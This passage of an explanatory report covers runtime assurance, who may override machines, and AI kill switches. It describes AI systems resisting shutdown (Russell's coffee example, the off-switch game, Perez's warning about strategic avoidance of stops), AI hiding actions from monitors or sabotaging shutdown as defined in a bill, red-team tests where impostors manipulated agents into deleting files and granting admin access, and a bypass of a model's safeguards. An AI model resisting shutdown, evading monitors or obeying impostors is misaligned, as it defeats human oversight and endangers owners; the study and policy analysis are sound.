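The same concern explains the system's priorities, which Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists in order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last, even though it is the system's purpose, because pilots tend to switch off a system that keeps interfering, and it can't prevent collisions when it is off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably be enough to get it switched off.

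"Do no harm" comes first because a faulty recovery could cause the crash it is meant to prevent. If the attitude sensor fails, for example, the system might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* says that a system following these priorities does nothing when it can't confirm that its sensors are right. The F-16 version also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when the jet is too slow to complete the manoeuvre.

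The pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one manually, choose a smaller safety margin for low flying, or turn the system off. The off switch made pilots trust the system more. It doesn't reduce protection for an unconscious pilot, who can't press it, but a pilot who is awake and disoriented could cancel a recovery they need.

### How many pilots it has saved

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the latest official count, 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. An earlier count by the laboratory, which included saves up to July 2020, was 11 pilots and 10 aircraft. *Auto GCAS*, by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, reports 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s.

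To count a save, someone must judge that the pilot would not have recovered in time. In the Arizona case, according to Lockheed Martin, the student woke up and pulled harder only after the system had begun the recovery. The FAA VAIL Project reports that F-16s had no crashes of this kind in more than eight years after the system was installed, and this evidence depends less on such judgements.

In 2016 the Air Force predicted that the system would save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining service life, and it has already saved more than that. The US Navy plans to fit it to its Super Hornet and Growler jets too, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

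### Giving control back

The simplest rule is to return control as soon as the machine is back inside the recoverable set. Hobbs and colleagues call this an *unlatched* design, and it can make the two controllers work against each other.

For example, a van might have to stay below 15 m/s while its faulty main controller always accelerates at 2 m/s². At 14.9 m/s, the van could break the limit before the next check, so the trusted controller brakes at 6 m/s². A tenth of a second later, the speed is a safe 14.3 m/s, so the main controller takes over again and reaches 14.9 m/s in 0.3 seconds. This cycle keeps the van below the limit but makes it brake hard 150 times a minute.

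Engineers call this *chatter*. It wears out brakes and other moving parts and is miserable for passengers. They can reduce it in several ways:

- **A margin.** The main controller gets the van back only when its speed has fallen below 12 metres per second. The van now brakes 30 times a minute.
- **A dwell time.** The trusted controller keeps control for at least 30 seconds and holds a steady speed. The van now brakes less than twice a minute.
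- **A latch.** The trusted controller keeps control until a separate condition is met, such as a person inspecting the van.

A dwell time must delay only the return to the main controller. If it also delayed the next handover to the trusted controller, the van could break the limit while the timer ran.

A margin and a dwell time make chatter less frequent but don't repair the fault. The van's speed doesn't show whether its main controller works, so after several takeovers in a short time the system should probably latch, staying on the fallback controller. Auto GCAS latches only briefly, keeping control until the jet is clear of the terrain. That suits a pilot who was distracted for a moment, but one who is still unconscious may need a second recovery. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a design that pairs an adaptive main controller with a simpler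 fallback and returns control to the main controller only when the system is both safe and stable.

Another solution is *active set invariance filtering*, which avoids switching by changing the main controller's command only as much as is needed to keep the machine safe. The filter would cut the van's acceleration from 2 m/s² to 1 m/s² at 14.9 m/s, and to zero at 15 m/s. The ride is much smoother, but the calculation is harder and generally needs more computing power.

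### The ASTM standard

The standards body ASTM published F3269, its standard for runtime assurance on unmanned aircraft, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The standard adds a fourth part to Sha's three, an *input manager* that checks data before the monitor and the trusted controller use it.

F3269 also distinguishes between two limits. The outer limit marks the edge of safe operation, and crossing it means the whole arrangement has failed. The inner limit triggers the handover. For the car, the outer limit is the obstacle, and the inner limit is 20.8 metres before it when the car is travelling at 15 metres per second. Designers have to account for every delay between the first sensor reading and the end of the recovery when they set the inner limit.

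An aircraft may rely on runtime assurance only in conditions where the monitor can detect trouble and a trusted controller can deal with it. For example, if a drone's monitor works day and night but its trusted controller needs daylight to land, the drone may rely on runtime assurance only during the day.

ASTM warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poor main controller. The more often the trusted controller has to take over, the more often a takeover will fail. Suppose one takeover in 10,000 fails. If the trusted controller has to take over once every 1,000 hours, a takeover will fail about once every 10 million hours. If it has to take over every hour, one will fail about once every 10,000 hours.

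The standard allows designers to upgrade the main controller after certification with little change to the approval. This helps with learned controllers, which their makers may retrain often. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) had already applied the 2017 version to them, and the 2021 version includes a machine-learning autopilot among its examples. But following the standard doesn't guarantee approval. When ASTM wrote it, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with such controllers.

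### When nobody can compute the recoverable set

The car's recoverable set depends on only two variables, its distance and its speed. The open-source ground-collision system uses 14 variables, including wind, weight and bank angle. Testing 100 values of each in every combination would take 10²⁸ calculations, which is too many to run.

Engineers can instead prove that a smaller region is safe. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one method, which uses an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) in the space of possible states. Staying inside the ellipsoid is safe, but the ellipsoid may leave out many states from which the machine could recover. The trusted controller then takes over too often, and the main controller's abilities may go mostly unused.

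The monitor can check whether the machine could recover from its next state by simulating one recovery, without mapping every recoverable state. Auto GCAS works this way. The simulation can stop once the machine reaches a condition it can maintain, such as being parked, circling at a safe height or staying in a safe orbit. However, predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go, so a machine that takes ten minutes to reach safety needs a much better model than one that takes ten seconds.

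*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement to verify the backup controller in advance. In designs of this kind, the backup proposes a complete plan for reaching safety after the main controller's next command. If the plan passes a check, the system stores it and carries out the command. If the plan fails, the system follows the last plan that passed. The system therefore always has a checked plan for reaching safety, even if the backup is a neural network that sometimes makes mistakes.

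Mehmood and colleagues proved that the design is safe. In simulations, they used it to prevent collisions in groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks that occasionally gave unsafe commands. The proof depends on the checker and its model of the aircraft rather than on the backup controller. If real aircraft turn more slowly than they do in the model, a plan can pass the check and still end in a collision.

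Checking plans during operation also takes time, which the machine may not have. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) sorts existing methods into formulas worked out in advance, checks made on demand, and stored approximations of the safe region. Its method identifies the necessary information at design time and constructs the safe region while the machine runs.

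### What the monitor can't see

A monitor can fail if its measurements are wrong, even when every calculation is correct. If the car's sensor overstates the distance to the obstacle by 3 metres, the trusted controller brakes 3 metres too late, and the car hits the obstacle at 3.4 to 5.5 metres per second.

When engineers know how large the error can be, they can add it to the margin and switch at 23.8 metres instead of 20.8. The input manager can catch some larger errors by comparing sensors or rejecting impossible values. Neither method works if the sensors miss the obstacle. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian had lost track of her, and a monitor using the same information would not have stopped the car. It therefore helps to give the monitor a different type of sensor from the main controller, such as radar where the main controller uses cameras.

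Auto GCAS switches itself off when an important sensor fails, which is reasonable because the aircraft usually has a competent pilot. A driverless car that switched off its monitor in the same way would be left with only its unverified controller, so it should stop while it still can if it loses the monitor.

The computer running the monitor can fail too. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the safety guarantee holds only if the decision logic and the trusted controller run correctly in every cycle, and that Sha's original design protects only against faults in the main controller. If all three share a processor and it freezes, nothing can take over. The decision logic and trusted controller therefore need separate hardware from the main controller, as a stop button does.

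### Agents with no braking distance

The hardest case is an AI agent that can send e-mails, run programs and spend money. Engineers can calculate how far a car can travel in a tenth of a second, but not the consequences of an e-mail. It's also unclear what a trusted controller would do after the agent sends a bad e-mail, since the controller can't unsend it.

One reply is to apply the braking rule only to things that can be measured, such as money. Suppose a shop can afford to lose $1,000 on an agent's purchases, and its trusted controller is a short script that cancels every order it can. The monitor then needs to track how much the agent has already spent on orders that can't be cancelled. If that amount is $940, the monitor should block another such order for $80 but can allow one that can be cancelled. If the agent could place three of these $80 orders between checks, the monitor would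 have to step in once the total passed $760.

Sha's sorting program suggests another approach: hold back the agent's work until something simpler has checked it. This works well when checking the work is easier than doing it. For example, a proof checker can verify a mathematical proof before anyone relies on it, no matter how strange the model that wrote it is. The approach works badly for legal advice or a letter to an angry customer, because no simple program can check whether they are right.

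Ramaswamy and Wang (2026), in *Managed Autonomy at Runtime*, propose a control system for software agents and robots, with five levels of permission and an automatic fallback. They tested it on a simulated assembly cell with three robot arms. Over 10,000 runs, it detected 99.6% of anomalies, compared with 2.1% for a single-agent baseline. The baseline is very weak, and the system still missed one anomaly in 250. The safety certificate covers the physical workspace, where the positions of the arms define what is safe. The paper doesn't show how to define a recoverable set for an agent with an e-mail account.

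For some actions, there may be no such set. Once an agent has sent a customer database to a stranger, the harm depends on what the stranger does with it, and no company controller can undo that. The company would do better to deny the agent access to the database, or to require a person's approval before the agent sends any of it outside the company.

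## Who may override, for how long, and how operation resumes

Overrides need limits because they give someone power over a machine that other people may depend on. That person may be absent, mistaken or an impostor, and even a justified stop can do harm if nobody has decided when it ends.

### Four questions about a stop

The law professor Perez argues that a stop button is only part of what it takes to stop a system. Someone also has to settle what can be stopped, who may stop it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. The answers differ between machines:

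| | Escalator | Chemical plant | Railway | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can be stopped? | The whole machine, at once | The process, in a set order | One train, with effects on the trains behind it | One part at a time, while others may carry on |
| Who may stop it? | Anyone nearby | Trained operators and regulators | Drivers and controllers, with passengers able to raise an alarm | The developer, the customer and the cloud company, each for its own part |
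| On what evidence? | A visible accident | Readings beyond a preset limit | Signals, and rules for each job | Mostly the company's own judgement |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Anybody's | Qualified experts' | Passengers' and staff's | Split between companies, with no set way to combine it |

An override can be deadly when the person authorized to make it doesn't know what the system is doing. On the night of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic, with too few hand brakes set to hold it. Air brakes supplied the rest of the holding force, but they needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. The air slowly leaked from the brakes, and the train rolled seven miles into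 the town, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people. The firefighters had the authority and good reason to stop the engine, but they didn't know it was helping to hold the train.

Oil refineries are less safe when the person who sees a hazard isn't allowed to act on it. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

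### What 1,213 incidents show

Perez also studied how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm, using 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded each report separately, and Perez settled their disagreements using rules fixed in advance. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

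Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 cases, or about 80%. In the other 241, the company most often chose to withdraw the product itself (76 cases), followed by orders from government agencies (58) and courts (41). Cloud companies and platforms cut off 34 systems. A technical cutoff inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch, stopped only 32.

In 340 of the 972 cases, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either nobody had the legal authority to require it or nobody had built the technology. Which of these was missing depended heavily on the type of system:

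| Type of system | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share lacking authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces an output for people to use | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Acts over many steps with little supervision | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The immediate need for autonomous systems, then, seems to be a stop that works. But the bottom row contains only 35 cases. Of the 30 that lacked the technology, 23 were vehicles or robots and only 6 were software agents, so the evidence is thin for the agents that now worry lawmakers most.

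The 80% figure also needs care because a database of failures tends to miss stops that worked without attracting notice. Perez counted only stops that interrupted a harm in progress, so a car crash that was over in a second counts as "no stop" even if the company grounded its fleet the next day.

The finding that authority was usually missing depends partly on a coding rule. Perez treated deepfakes and similar material spread through online platforms as lacking a legal remedy, although reliable technical screening doesn't exist either. Harms from false or misleading information account for 236 of the 506 cases that lacked authority. If all 236 were counted as lacking technology instead, the share of all cases lacking authority would fall from 80% to 43%.

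The two models agreed about 80% of the time on what had stopped the system, but only about 60% of the time on whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases where the models had agreed and changed the answer in 5, so agreement between models doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

### The button nobody pressed

In February 2026, riders at Davis station, near Boston, walked past a man trapped by an escalator, although the hazard was in plain sight and they were allowed to stop the machine. After his death, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the stop buttons. In July the same escalator trapped a second person, and someone stopped it within about two minutes. One case isn't enough to establish that the campaign worked, particularly since the first accident had been in the news, but reminding riders takes little effort.

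Washington's transit authority, by contrast, once avoided publicising its escalators' stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs in 1989, after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

The British train company Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. Railways punish misuse with fines, and many also limit what the alarm can do. On modern trains, an alarm pulled at a platform applies the brakes, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform. Continuing is sensible if there is a fire on board, because stopping in a tunnel could trap passengers with the smoke.

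A passenger who pulls an alarm may not know what it does. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station on the London Underground. The passengers pulled the alarm, which worked as designed, but they saw little or no response and couldn't open the doors, and about 13 of them climbed out onto the track. If a button sends a request instead of stopping the machine, the person pressing it needs to know that someone has received the request and what will happen next.

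### The stranger who gave the order

Some AI agents have shut down at the request of people who had no authority over them. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which twenty invited researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents that had e-mail accounts, chat access and control of their own computers. One researcher posed as an agent's owner. The agent refused at first, but in a new conversation, where it had no record of the earlier attempt, it accepted the false identity without checking. It then complied with requests to shut down, delete its files and hand over administrative access.

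In another test, a researcher who did not own the agent complained that it had named them publicly without permission. The complaint was fair, but the researcher rejected each remedy and demanded a larger one, until the agent agreed to leave the chat server and refused to answer other users. The agent's owner ended this by telling it to stay.

These are demonstrations by people looking for weaknesses, and they don't show how often such attacks succeed. In the same study, agents resisted some other attempts at manipulation. Still, the demonstrations show that a system that obeys any convincing stop command gives strangers an easy way to disable it.

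### Checking a stop command

A properly authenticated stop command should let the receiving equipment check several things:

- **Identity.** A digital signature or similar proof shows who sent the command.
- **Permission.** The sender may be genuine but entitled to stop only one robot, not the whole fleet.
- **Freshness.** A time stamp or serial number prevents someone from recording a genuine command and sending it again next week.

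The equipment making these checks should be separate from the AI agent. Perez argues that the agent should be unable to decide whether it must obey a valid command or to disable the mechanism that enforces the command. This also protects against impostors, because they can't use charm or emotional pressure to forge a signature.

Strict checks can also lock out a genuine supervisor, so it makes sense to require less proof for actions that do less damage. A delivery company might let any employee pause a robot for ten minutes, but require a supervisor's key to keep it stopped for a day and two keys to erase its memory. In the impersonation test, the agent accepted the stranger's word as enough proof for every action. If that had only been enough to pause the agent, the owner would have lost some time but kept the files.

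### One person or two

A *two-person rule* requires two people to agree before an action takes effect. Airlines normally apply a version of it to engine shutdowns, requiring the second pilot to confirm which engine is affected before anyone shuts it down, because shutting down the wrong one can be fatal. On TransAsia Flight 235, which crashed in Taipei in 2015, one engine lost power after take-off and the captain shut down the other, which was working, and 43 people died. Even with the rule, a second pilot under pressure may not catch the mistake.

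Suppose *n* people are watching a machine, and each independently recognises a real emergency in time with probability *d*. If any one of them can stop it, the chance that nobody does is

(1 − *d*)ⁿ

If two have to agree, the stop also fails when exactly one person notices, so the chance of a missed emergency rises to

(1 − *d*)ⁿ + *nd*(1 − *d*)ⁿ⁻¹

Suppose each of five operators notices 70% of emergencies and presses the button by mistake on 1% of quiet days. For simplicity, mistaken presses by two operators on the same day count as agreement.

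| Rule | Emergencies missed | Quiet days with a needless stop |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 0.2% | 4.9% |
| Any two of the five | 3.1% | 0.1% |

The two-person rule makes needless stops about fifty times rarer and missed emergencies about thirteen times more common. One person should be enough to stop an escalator or a saw, where a needless stop does little harm and a missed one can kill. For an aircraft engine or a city's water supply, it makes more sense to use a guarded control and require a second person's agreement.

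The same machine can have different rules for stopping and restarting. Anyone in a factory should be able to stop a press, but restarting it might require the operator and a supervisor to agree that nobody is inside.

The calculation assumes that people act independently, and bystanders often don't. If each of twenty riders had a 20% chance of pressing an escalator's button regardless of the others, the chance that none did would be only about 1%. But a rider who sees nineteen people walk past may conclude that nothing is wrong, or that the button is for staff.

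### Bypasses that expire

Maintenance staff at a chemical plant sometimes have to switch off a safeguard, for instance to replace a sensor without shutting down the process. They may then forget to switch it back on. IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industry, allows a plant to keep running with a safety device bypassed only if other measures provide enough protection. For example, someone might watch a gauge and stand ready to close a valve by hand.

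Limiting how long a bypass can last makes a large difference to risk. The monthly-tested switch from the discussion of kill switches has about a 0.37% chance of failing when needed. Bypassing it for one eight-hour shift a year adds about 0.09 percentage points. If someone forgets to remove the bypass for 30 days, that adds 8.2 points, over twenty times the risk from the switch's ordinary faults.

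A bypass can be set to cancel itself at the end of the shift, but if the job is running late and the technician still has the sensor disconnected, the safeguard will come back on, treat the missing signal as a hazard and shut down the plant. An alarm should sound half an hour before the bypass expires, so that a supervisor can extend it if the other protection is still in place. The next shift also needs to know about the bypass, since the technician who set it may have gone home.

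### Trading halts

Stock exchanges use overrides that last seconds or minutes. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within about half an hour. At 2:45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in a heavily traded stock-index future for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and then rose.

Five seconds is a long time for trading software, and the pause gave other buyers a chance to enter the market. But it was not the only reason for the recovery, and it covered only CME's market. Some shares kept falling for several more minutes, a few of them to a penny, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

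US regulators then introduced *limit up-limit down* rules for individual shares. For most of the day, a large company's shares can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the past five minutes. The limits are wider for smaller companies and for cheap shares. If the market for a share stays at a limit for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes. The exchange that lists the share then reopens trading with an auction, which collects orders and finds a single price at which the most shares can change hands. The exchange can extend the pause if buyers and sellers are still too far apart.

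The auction matters because a problem can outlast the countdown. On 24 August 2015, these rules produced nearly 1,300 halts in 471 shares and funds. Some were in funds that own other shares, and traders struggled to price these funds when the shares they held weren't trading normally. The rules now require other exchanges to wait for the listing exchange's auction before resuming trading.

Leases and time-limited halts have opposite effects if nobody renews them. A robot stops when its lease expires, whereas a share starts returning to trading when its five-minute halt expires. An expiring halt therefore suits a system that would do more harm by staying stopped too long than by restarting too early. It would be reckless to use one for a plant with a cracked reactor.

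### The pause window that had closed

Balancer is a cryptocurrency exchange that runs on *smart contracts*, programs on a blockchain that people generally can't change after release. Its users deposit money in shared pools. In its second version, the operators could pause a pool in an emergency, but only during a *pause window* that opened when the software for that type of pool was released and closed some months later. Any pause still in force when the window closed would end automatically soon afterward.

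The time limit protected depositors from the operators. Someone who can pause a pool at any time can also freeze everyone's money, by choice or because a court or a criminal forces them to. The limit relied on serious bugs showing up early.

On 3 November 2025, attackers exploited a rounding error in some of these pools and took more than $100 million. Balancer confirmed that many of the affected pools had been running for years and were past their pause windows, so nobody could pause them. It paused the pools still inside their windows. The closed windows removed the main way to limit the damage, although they didn't cause the theft, and a fast attacker might have emptied some pools before anyone reacted.

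Balancer's designers had made the power to pause a pool expire. They could instead have kept the power and limited each use of it. Suppose the operators could pause a pool for at most seven days and then had to wait 30 days before pausing it again. They could never keep it frozen for more than about a fifth of the time, and they could still pause it when a five-year-old bug came to light. An attacker could strike during the 30-day wait, so the operators would need to fix the bug or let depositors withdraw their money before the pause ended.

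### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government stopped Anthropic's newest AI models with almost none of these details settled in advance. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, was available only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and infrastructure. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Axios reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

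According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everybody, which went much further than the order. The order also didn't fit the danger well, since an American criminal could use the same method.

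The government used an export control, which is meant to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands. It never published the directive or its legal basis. Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

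The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 in late June. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a *classifier*, a program that screens the model's use, to block the demonstrated bypass.

### What has to happen before a restart

Aviation has a more developed procedure. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after two crashes and before anyone had established the cause. It set no date for the aircraft's return. Twenty months later it lifted the order and published a list of corrections that every aircraft needed before its next flight, including changes to the flight-control software. Airlines also had to retrain their pilots. Perez describes the sequence as halt, investigation, repair, independent checking and conditional return, and finds nothing like it in AI law.

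Fable 5's return had some of the same steps, but outsiders had no published standard by which to judge the repair. Blocking one known bypass is a fairly weak standard. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to use the bypass and all of them fail. They can be about 95% confident that it now works less than 1% of the time, because if it worked 1% of the time, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be

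0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

With millions of users, even a success rate of one in a thousand might be too high. The test also provides little evidence about bypasses that nobody has tried yet. A regulator could reasonably require new attacks by testers who didn't build the classifier, then a limited release during which the company can quickly withdraw the model again.

An order to halt an AI model should state in advance which problem the company has to fix, how good the fix must be and who will check it. Otherwise the company has to guess what will satisfy the government, and officials can keep changing their minds. The order should not require perfect safety, because no AI model meets that standard and the halt would never end.

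### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), bill H.R. 9917, would give the government a dedicated shutdown power. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to:

- stop running the model;
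- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use;
- shut the system down.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these, or another proportionate step, after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, an AI system hiding its actions from a monitor, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

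Several deadlines would apply:

| Time limit | Action | If nothing happens |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days after learning of an incident | The company reports it | The company faces a fine |
| 48 hours after an order | The company may ask the Secretary to reconsider | It loses this option |
| 5 days after that request | The Secretary decides | The request fails |
| 60 days after an order | The company may ask a federal appeals court to review it | It loses this option |

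The order stays in force while the company asks for reconsideration. This is reasonable in an emergency, since a dangerous model shouldn't keep running during the review. But because silence counts as refusal, the Secretary can reject a request without giving reasons, and a company might be shut down for a week before it learns its request was refused.

The bill doesn't set an end date for the order, require the Secretary to renew it or specify what the company must do to resume operation. It does require the company to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its operating records, which would help investigators and make a restart possible.

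Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the Act's rules, or $20 million a day for defying an order. The larger fine would far exceed the daily revenue of a company that only just meets the threshold of $500 million a year, which is about $1.4 million a day. But a company earning $50 billion a year from a model takes in about $137 million a day, so paying the fine could be cheaper than obeying. The government could also seek a court order, which would probably worry such a company more.

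The bill's definition of an incident is too narrow in some ways and too broad in others. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the bill addresses the problems behind both the Fable 5 shutdown and the Hugging Face intrusion. But the definition excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test of an unreleased model. The agents arguably left the test when they reached the open internet, but a court would have to decide. Fable 5 had a safeguard that researchers could bypass, which doesn't clearly fit any of the definitions.

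"Loss of control" has no minimum level of harm, so read literally, it could include an agent that books an unwanted meeting. The requirement that the Secretary's response be proportionate should prevent a shutdown in such a minor case, though it leaves a lot to the Secretary's judgement.

Lieu, a Democrat, and Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, the newly elected House Democratic caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. In September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the senator was about to introduce a separate bill, also with no timetable for a vote.

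### Europe's stop button

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The supplier must build in this capability, while the organisation using the system must assign the overseers and must suspend its own use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

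Perez notes that the Act doesn't give any public authority the right to press this button. Regulators can order a company to withdraw or recall a system, but that procedure is separate and slower. The Act also doesn't define a safe state. A safe state is easy enough to recognise in a parked car, but much harder in an agent that has made only some of the bookings for a holiday.

When one company builds a product on another's model, the duty to provide a stop can also pass to the company less able to stop the system. This is because a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the original supplier's legal duties, even if the supplier still runs the model on its own servers.

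None of these duties apply yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. It also points out that many AI agents may not count as high-risk, because the category depends largely on a system's intended use. A general-purpose assistant could therefore do a great deal of damage without being classified as high-risk.

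Other countries have done little more. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven, three of which apply while a system is running. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibility most fully. After a serious incident, developers and suppliers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can also order a suspension.

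### Should governments hold the switch?

The Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to stop their systems and would let the government order them to do so. The requirement is easier to defend than the government power. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who supports the bill, says no current law guarantees that a company could shut down a malfunctioning model. Perez's study, though limited, suggests that a working stop is the feature autonomous systems most often lack.

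The strongest argument for the government's power is that the company running a dangerous system usually profits from keeping it on. The company may also be wrong about the danger, or under pressure from competitors who won't stop. And the government has shown that it will act without a dedicated law. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" in June. A dedicated statute would at least define the offence and give the company a way to go to court.

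Critics can use the same episode to argue against a permanent power. An official with incomplete technical knowledge shut down a widely used product over a flaw whose seriousness was in dispute, and a permanent power would make that easier to repeat. A government could also threaten a shutdown to punish a company for political reasons or to extract unrelated concessions. Court review helps, but a company that wins after two months may already have lost its customers. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the halt for treating every rig as equally dangerous, but the government issued a new order with the same effect. Drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

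A national shutdown could also harm people who had nothing to do with the incident. If hospitals and power companies all rely on one model, an order to turn it off would trigger thousands of fallbacks at once. The bill directs the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and suggests milder steps such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version. These steps would work only if the companies had already prepared them.

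The power would also be of little use against a fast-moving disaster, because the Secretary has to establish that an incident has happened and consult two other officials, while an agent can do serious damage in minutes. The order might have no effect on a copy of the model running on a stolen computer or in another country. The power is better suited to cases where a company knows its system keeps misbehaving and refuses to turn it off.

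On balance, there is a good case for a government power that is easy to use briefly but hard to extend. The US Clean Air Act similarly lets the regulator issue an emergency order by itself when going to court first isn't practicable, but the order lasts no more than 60 days. Perez proposes the same principle for AI. Each order would state its reasons and the conditions for resuming operation, and would expire after a short period unless the government showed again that it was necessary.

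An expiry date on an order shutting down a model would put pressure on officials to finish their investigation. But if they missed the deadline, a model that was still dangerous could run again. The law could reduce that risk by allowing only restricted service after the order expired, with the model's most dangerous abilities blocked until someone had checked the repair.

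## Whether the controlled system has reason to accept an override

Unlike a train, a capable AI agent can work out that an override will keep it from finishing its task, and Perez warns that such a system could act strategically to avoid a stop. Operators can keep the stop path outside the agent's reach, but an agent that talks to people might still persuade them not to use it, so it would be safer if the agent had no reason to try.

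An AI doesn't need to fear death to have a reason to resist being switched off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so protecting itself from the switch serves the goal. Many other goals create the same incentive. Here, words such as "prefer" and "want" describe the pattern in a system's choices and imply nothing about feelings.

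### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models the problem as a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is.

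Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth, on average,

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to an overseer who always judges correctly, a good action goes ahead and a bad one doesn't, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the overseer errs at rate *e*, blocking good actions and allowing bad ones equally often, deferring is worth

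0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

Deferring is worth more than 2 as long as the overseer's error rate, *e*, is below 0.4. An overseer who presses the switch at random has an error rate of 0.5, which makes deferring worth only 1. The robot benefits from the switch only because the overseer's decision carries information about whether the action is good. Lightning could also turn the robot off, but it carries no such information, so the robot has reason to avoid it.

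Asking does not reduce utility in this game. If waiting for an answer lowers utility by 1, because the overseer is busy or the opportunity is passing, deferring is worthwhile only if *e* is below 0.3.

### When the system is surer than its overseer

Let *p* be the robot's estimate of the chance that the action is good. Deferring is then worth 10(*p* − *e*) and acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1). If *p* is above one half, deferring is better when

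*e* < 1 − *p*

In other words, the robot should defer if the overseer is less likely to be wrong than it is.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Deferring pays if the overseer's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 1% |

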